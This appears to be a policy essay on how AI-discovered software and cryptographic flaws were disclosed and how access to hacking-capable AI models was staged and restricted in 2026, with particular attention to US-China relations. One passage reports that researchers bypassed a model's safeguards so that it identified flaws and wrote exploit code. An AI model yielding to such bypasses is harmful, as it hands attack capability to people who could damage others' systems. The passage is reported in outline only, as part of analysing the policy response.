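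A government that keeps a software flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed to it. The NSA used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. After thieves obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May North Korean hackers used it in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

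Rivals can also find the flaw on their own. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders find and disclose 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. This estimate leaves out flaws that another spy agency finds and keeps secret. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied browsers and other widely used software and put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. The next table shows what such rates would mean for flaws kept secret for different lengths of time, with a higher rate added for comparison.

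| Chance per year that someone else finds the flaw | Chance during a 90-day embargo | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.4% | 21% |
| 20% | 5% | 59% |
| 50% | 16% | 94% |

Better flaw-finding AI will probably raise the yearly rate at which different parties find the same flaw, especially if rivals have similar models. A state that expects its rival to find the same flaws soon has less reason to keep them secret, so similar models could make governments more willing to disclose flaws.

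### The cryptography findings of 2026

Late in 2026, AI companies found weaknesses that could take years to fix. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments want everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems.

Anthropic published the findings that endangered nobody. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On November 30, the company published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards, along with computer-checked proofs. One paper presented a quantum attack on certain lattices. Goldwasser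 (2026) explained in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need astronomical computing resources to threaten today's systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed that post-quantum cryptography was safe, according to Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026).

The companies withheld a different set of findings, which do affect cryptography in use. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries to the government. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," but that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch immediately. The agencies did not name the affected systems.

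Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. They said the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, and they now plan to switch their own systems earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027. They restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

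Some outsiders knew more than the public did. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, saying his firm had received a briefing but could not give all the details. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies' private talks with the NSA and CAISI had begun in the summer.

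| Who | What they knew by December 5 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings and methods |
| NSA and CAISI | What the companies had reported privately since the summer |
| Britain's NCSC | At least that the discovery is valid and affects algorithms in use |
| Cloudflare | Some details that it could not repeat |
| The public | Weaknesses exist, and the post-quantum standards do not share them |

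In an ordinary embargo, companies have to keep the patch secret because it reveals the flaw. Here the replacement standards already existed and relied on different mathematics, so governments could tell everybody how to protect themselves without describing the attack. But they could not avoid giving hints. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda guessed from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common cryptographic method, were broken or much weaker than people had thought, and he also inferred that the attack needs no quantum computer. A rival's cryptographers could reason the same way and learn where to look.

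The secrecy also made it harder for defenders to judge how urgent the switch was. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week of increasingly dire rumors, including fears for banks. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a US official having to assure people that nobody was draining their bank accounts and that they didn't need to hoard food. Since 2025, Project Zero has named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the details. The US agencies told the public less, perhaps because an expert can learn more from the name of an algorithm than from the name of a product.

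#### Should the research pause?

The US government reportedly tried to slow the discoveries themselves. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement did not announce a pause. According to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA disputed reports that it had made such a request.

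One argument for a pause is that research nobody has done can't be stolen. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal their work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure and close coordination with security agencies but opposes slowing discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Other countries can also find the same mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted this argument in their statement. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

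A pause also uses up a larger share of the lead when the lead is short. One of the sources in Geo News said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. By those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead, or a quarter to a half if the gap is four to eight months. Defenders could switch just as quickly while the research continued, so their need to switch would not justify losing that time.

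The case for careful disclosure seems stronger than the case for a pause. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, although their statement does not say whether they found the same ones. US policy gives the government until the end of 2030 to phase out equipment that can't support the new methods. At a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, someone else is more likely than not to find a weakness that is kept secret for four years. Switching also won't protect messages that spies have already recorded, which they can decrypt whenever they get the decryption method.

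### What China learned

No public evidence shows that the United States, Anthropic or OpenAI told China anything before the public warning, though private contacts are possible. Chinese readers got that warning almost at once. iFeng's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026) appeared just before 7 a.m. in Beijing on December 3, when it was still December 2 in Washington. A later summary of the companies' joint statement by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026), mentions their report to the US government but no notice to China.

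China therefore seems to have received the advice to switch at the same time as everyone else, but not the findings. Even the advice may be less useful to China. Its own elliptic-curve standard, SM2, uses 256-bit curves, so it is weak too if Valsorda is right in guessing that the attack works on such curves in general. China could adopt the American post-quantum standards, which are public, but it has been developing its own. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that China did not publish its 119 proposals for testing until September.

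Chinese officials may conclude that the NSA will be able to read some Chinese traffic for years before China can replace its encryption. That would give the United States a first-mover advantage, and public advice to switch encryption does little to remove it.

Chinese researchers are also using AI to find weaknesses. Researchers at a Finnish and a Chinese university compiled 556 security findings on the Chinese proposals, and Chinese models helped with 63 of them, including 25 critical ones. Separately, Shanghai AI Laboratory found weaknesses in three proposals and told their designers. These results make it less plausible that a pause in American research would stop the field, but they do not show that China could repeat the American discoveries, because new proposals are much easier to break than methods that have survived decades of attempts.

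### Channels for warnings

A government that wanted to warn its rival privately would need a reliable way to reach it. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Washington and Moscow made a similar arrangement in 1971, promising to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that could lead to war. Such a channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

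Even a working channel might not cover a case like the cryptography findings. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry group, distinguishes warnings about future risks from reports of past incidents. Companies usually report incidents to an authority because a rule requires it, but share warnings voluntarily and in all directions. A mathematical weakness that nobody has exploited is not yet an incident, so if the American and Chinese governments want to hear about such weaknesses, they would have to agree on that separately.

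AI companies already have a channel for warnings. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in their models, such as ways around the safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at cyberattacks.

Under the agreement, the receiving company may use the information only for safety and security. Anthropic could therefore warn OpenAI that Anthropic's latest model had become dangerously good at hacking, and OpenAI would know what to test for without getting the model. But OpenAI's researchers would also learn that such a capability was within reach, and the agreement can't remove that knowledge.

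The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements, though it gives no figures. It has piloted the arrangement with six American companies or their subsidiaries (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and wants to add other frontier developers. It warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting requirements. China's 48-hour rule could have that effect if a Chinese company joined, because the others would expect some of what they told it to reach the Chinese state.

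### A patch cannot attack anyone

Coordinated disclosure works well among rivals partly because they depend on the same software. Microsoft and Google lose customers if attackers exploit a shared flaw, so both want it fixed. But two rival governments may each prefer that the other's networks stay vulnerable. An agreement to disclose flaws is most attractive to them when both use the product heavily at home and have about equal access to each other's systems.

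An embargo can also end safely, because a flaw is useless to attackers once everyone has installed the patch. A model that finds flaws remains dangerous even after its owner has repaired all of its own systems. Delaying the model's release doesn't make it harmless, because it can still find new flaws in other people's systems that no existing patch fixes.

A new method of attacking encryption falls between the two. Once everyone has switched to encryption based on different mathematics, the method no longer works on new messages, but it can still decrypt old ones and may help people find ways to attack other systems. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had reason to publish the remedy and withhold the method.

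Rival states could do something similar with flaws that AI finds in software they both use. Each could send the other patches but not the model that found the flaws, which would make both safer without giving either a new means of attack. But each could also report the flaws that endanger its own networks and hide those that endanger only its rival's.

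## What staged access to AI models did in 2026

In 2026, American AI companies and the US government gave the models best at hacking to chosen organizations first and kept them from China, which is close to the opposite of simultaneous release. Staged access goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months because it feared misuse.

### Mythos and the request in Singapore

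Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected attackers to have something similar soon, and wanted the partners and other organizations to find and repair flaws first. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

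Google was one of the launch partners, so Anthropic gave a direct competitor a model that it would not sell to the public. Google got the model for security work, and only through an interface, but this was still much more access than Anthropic offered any Chinese organization.

Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a program that many products use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. The developers of both programs had fixed these flaws by the announcement. For many others that still had no patch, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that did not describe the flaw but could later prove that Anthropic had known about it.

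At a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank soon pressed Anthropic's staff to let China use Mythos, but they refused. According to telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarizes a report in *The New York Times*, the request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

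The request is weak evidence of China's intentions, because a government that wanted to repair its banks' software would have asked for the same model as one that wanted to attack American banks. The alarm is still understandable. That spring, China Books Review proposed a compromise in which Anthropic itself would scan Chinese software, but there is no sign that either side suggested it.

OpenAI announced its own program, Daybreak, on May 12. *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (Turner, 2026) reports that it builds on an earlier program that let vetted organizations use certain models to find and fix flaws. Daybreak has several levels of access, and OpenAI reserved the highest, which provides GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialized work under controlled conditions. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend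 themselves."

OpenAI therefore checked applicants, whereas Anthropic began with a list of partners. The two approaches have since grown more alike. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support over six months (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for which security teams can apply.

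### The government begins to choose the users

At first, the companies decided who could use these models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that proposed a larger role for the government. Under the order:

1. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment.
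2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

From China's point of view, the 30 days are the most worrying part, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. The order calls for conditions on how the government uses the models, but China cannot check whether the NSA follows them.

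A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

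The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had every reason to play down the problem, but if those tests are right, the order denied the whole world, including America's allies, a capability that a Chinese model already had.

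The government may have been worried about more than those few flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so a broader way around the safeguards could have given any customer the capabilities that Anthropic was trying to reserve for its partners. Anthropic says nobody had found one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order did not follow a clear, fair process set out in law.

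Access then changed several times within a month:

| Date | What happened | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| June 26 | The government approved Mythos 5 for some partners | A set of US organizations |
| June 26 | OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5, a day after the government lifted its controls | Anthropic's customers worldwide |
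| July 9 | OpenAI's planned date for releasing GPT-5.6 generally | The public |

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the companies taking part, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI shared their names with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners who need them.

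In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited an anonymous source who said future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. The government had just launched Gold Eagle, a program with private companies to find and fix software flaws, and a source said it would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. A White House official denied this and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies."

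The denial is consistent with the text of the executive order but not with how the government treated Anthropic. The administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after forcing Anthropic to withdraw a product. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, but it had good grounds to think that refusing could lead to an order.

### How those left out reacted

Chinese officials fear that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. They also resent that Anthropic denies China access even for ordinary use. They were preparing responses, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Sanctions on Anthropic would be mostly symbolic because it does not operate in China.

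This is what a security dilemma would look like. Anthropic presents Glasswing as defensive, but it also wrote in the announcement that models like Mythos are a reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead." A Chinese official who read both statements could not know which one would guide the American government. Still, the responses the officials reportedly considered were economic, not military.

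Some Chinese observers see the restrictions as part of a pattern, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks. They think the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when the lead is large. They also think it tries to stop others from getting a strategic technology once it has that technology itself. Countries without nuclear weapons raised a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

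China has used the restrictions to present itself as the more generous partner. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South (Asia Times, 2026). The American order probably didn't produce these partnerships, since it came only five weeks before the conference and agreements with so many governments usually take longer to prepare. But it did give other countries a reason to want a second supplier.

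In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models, especially open ones, to become an attractive backup for some uses. A foreign hospital that depends on Fable 5 can lose it overnight, as happened in June, but nobody can switch off a model whose weights the hospital has downloaded. Leicht also thought no other country was close enough in chips and data centers to make the Trump administration reconsider.

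America's partners had expected to have access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but by Anthropic's account, the June order made no exception for allies. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its partners in the US and abroad. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that countries' need for "tech sovereignty" was a major theme at the G7 summit in June, though foreign leaders also knew they could not rely on homegrown AI alone.

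Singapore, a close American partner, responded more calmly. In July, a member of parliament asked how the government would secure access to frontier AI against further American restrictions. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied that frontier models were useful for advanced research and cybersecurity but made up a small share of demand (MDDI, 2026). It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, so it would use several suppliers. This suggests that losing a frontier model for a few weeks is a nuisance for most users and a serious problem mainly for those who defend networks, whom staged access is supposed to help.

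China also restricts access to some of its own AI. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max, a very large model from 2025. Early in 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Both steps came before Mythos, so they were not a response to it. The American restrictions did not immediately make Chinese companies more secretive either, since Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 that it would publish Kimi K3's weights.

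### How much defenders gained

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how many flaws defenders repair in that time.

Anthropic's lead over other American companies was short. On June 26, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of its new model, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI said its model also produced only about a third as much text. About two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to sell the model to the public with safeguards. The result on this one benchmark does not establish that the two models are equally capable. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own.

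The lead over China lasted longer. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview was announced and was still clearly behind the best American models at hacking. Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months would put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos between late 2026 and the spring of 2027. Defenders will therefore have had at least three months, and perhaps as much as a year, before China can match what Mythos could do in April.

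They seem to have repaired only a small share of the flaws in that time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by the security company VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

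This figure probably understates the benefit. Anthropic's count may omit flaws that companies find and fix in their own products using Mythos, and the makers of Firefox alone fixed hundreds of bugs with the model's help. Some of the reports may also have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them. Still, the figure suggests that repairs have become the bottleneck. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, and AI's ability to write thousands of reports doesn't help them read those reports much faster.

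Anthropic's first budget was poorly suited to this problem because it set aside up to 25 times as much for use of the model as for donations to open-source security groups. Some of the larger sum pays for repairs, since the model can write patches as well as find flaws. But a maintainer still has to check each patch before millions of people install it.

A hypothetical example shows how much the speed of repairs matters. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws and repair a fixed share of the remaining ones each month. Suppose also that the rival will be able to find all of the flaws once it has an equally good model.

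| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | Flaws left after 3 months | Flaws left after 6 months | Flaws left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 857 | 735 | 540 |
| 10% | 729 | 531 | 282 |
| 20% | 512 | 262 | 69 |

With a 5% repair rate, doubling the head start from six months to 12 would lower the number of flaws left from 735 to 540. Doubling the repair rate to 10% instead would leave slightly fewer flaws after only six months. A government can't easily add six months to its lead, but it can speed up repairs, for example by paying maintainers, without keeping anything from anyone.

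Defenders may also gain less from early access than the headlines suggested. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not determine how much better it was at finding them in practice. Defenders mainly need to find flaws so they can repair them. Knowing how to exploit flaws helps them decide which to fix first, but it is much more useful to attackers. If Epoch AI is right, keeping Mythos from attackers did more good than giving it to defenders, and releasing it to nobody would have achieved much of the same benefit.

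### Did exclusion speed up China's work?

Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that more American curbs will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. This is plausible, but Chinese officials and companies have said much the same about American chip controls for years, and they wanted frontier AI long before Anthropic refused to share Mythos.

The timing of Kimi K3 doesn't help settle the matter. The model appeared five weeks after the American order of June 12, but large models take months to plan and train, so the project must have begun before the order. The announcement of Mythos in April might have influenced the last stages of Kimi K3's training. Moonshot AI was also competing with dozens of other Chinese companies, which was reason enough to hurry.

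If exclusion had made Chinese companies concentrate on hacking, their models should have started catching up faster in this area. Published measurements show no sign of that, but they cover only a few months and only models that outsiders can test. They would not include a secret government project, which is the most likely response to a perceived weapon.

Agreeing to the request in Singapore could have sped up China's work even more. Exclusion gives a rival more reason to build its own model, but access makes building one easier, because the rival can distill the shared model without using fraudulent accounts. Chinese companies already had plenty of motivation, so better access to American models would probably have helped them more than another reason to catch up.

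### Did exclusion lead to talks?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced little. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs reports that the Trump administration then showed little interest in resuming the talks.

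That changed after Anthropic announced Mythos. On April 24, 17 days later, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. In July, Reuters reported plans for an official dialogue. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments announced the incident channel. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that they had also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange in November. Analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely anytime soon, because both countries see AI as central to their economic and military competition. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) described no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

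Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, but also that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes.

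Supporters of an American lead expect it to make China more willing to accept limits. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Xi's call required no concession from China, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that slow the leader down. A Chinese commitment to limit its own models would be a stronger sign of American leverage, and none of the results reported from these meetings included one.

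Geopolitechs makes the best case that Mythos restarted the dialogue. The model frightened both governments, and they began to talk within weeks. The article also explains that restricting the model could have given the United States reasons to seek talks. Testing models before release slows American companies, so Washington would want China to test its models too. Keeping a dangerous model from terrorists is also pointless if they can download a similar one from a Chinese company.

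Other explanations fit the same dates. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, with trade high on the agenda, so they could have discussed AI even without Mythos. Singer thinks talks became more promising because China had begun to take extreme risks seriously, and cites Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for such risks. Chinese state media instead attributed the talks to American fear that China was gaining the upper hand. By September, public warnings from former employees of the leading AI companies had also made Americans more worried about AI.

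Even if Mythos did bring the two governments together, keeping it from China may not have been the reason. A model that can break into banks and power grids would also have alarmed both governments, perhaps even more, if Anthropic had sold it to everyone. Exclusion does partly explain the fear that Chinese officials reportedly felt, because they worry about what the United States can do with a model that China lacks. But that fear led them to prepare sanctions as well as to seek a friendly tone at the talks.

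There has been no year in which a model like Mythos appeared and the United States shared it with China, so the closest comparison is 2024. That year, the United States was already keeping its best chips from China, no AI model could hack nearly as well as Mythos, and the talks in Geneva made no progress. China was excluded in both years, so the models' capabilities explain the change better than exclusion does. The comparison is rough because China was also closer to the frontier in 2026 and the two presidents were on better terms.

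Exclusion also makes some kinds of cooperation harder to arrange. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts suspect the United States could use joint safety tests to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. They also doubt that an American promise would survive the next election. They have some reason for that doubt, because every foreign customer lost access to an American model overnight in June.
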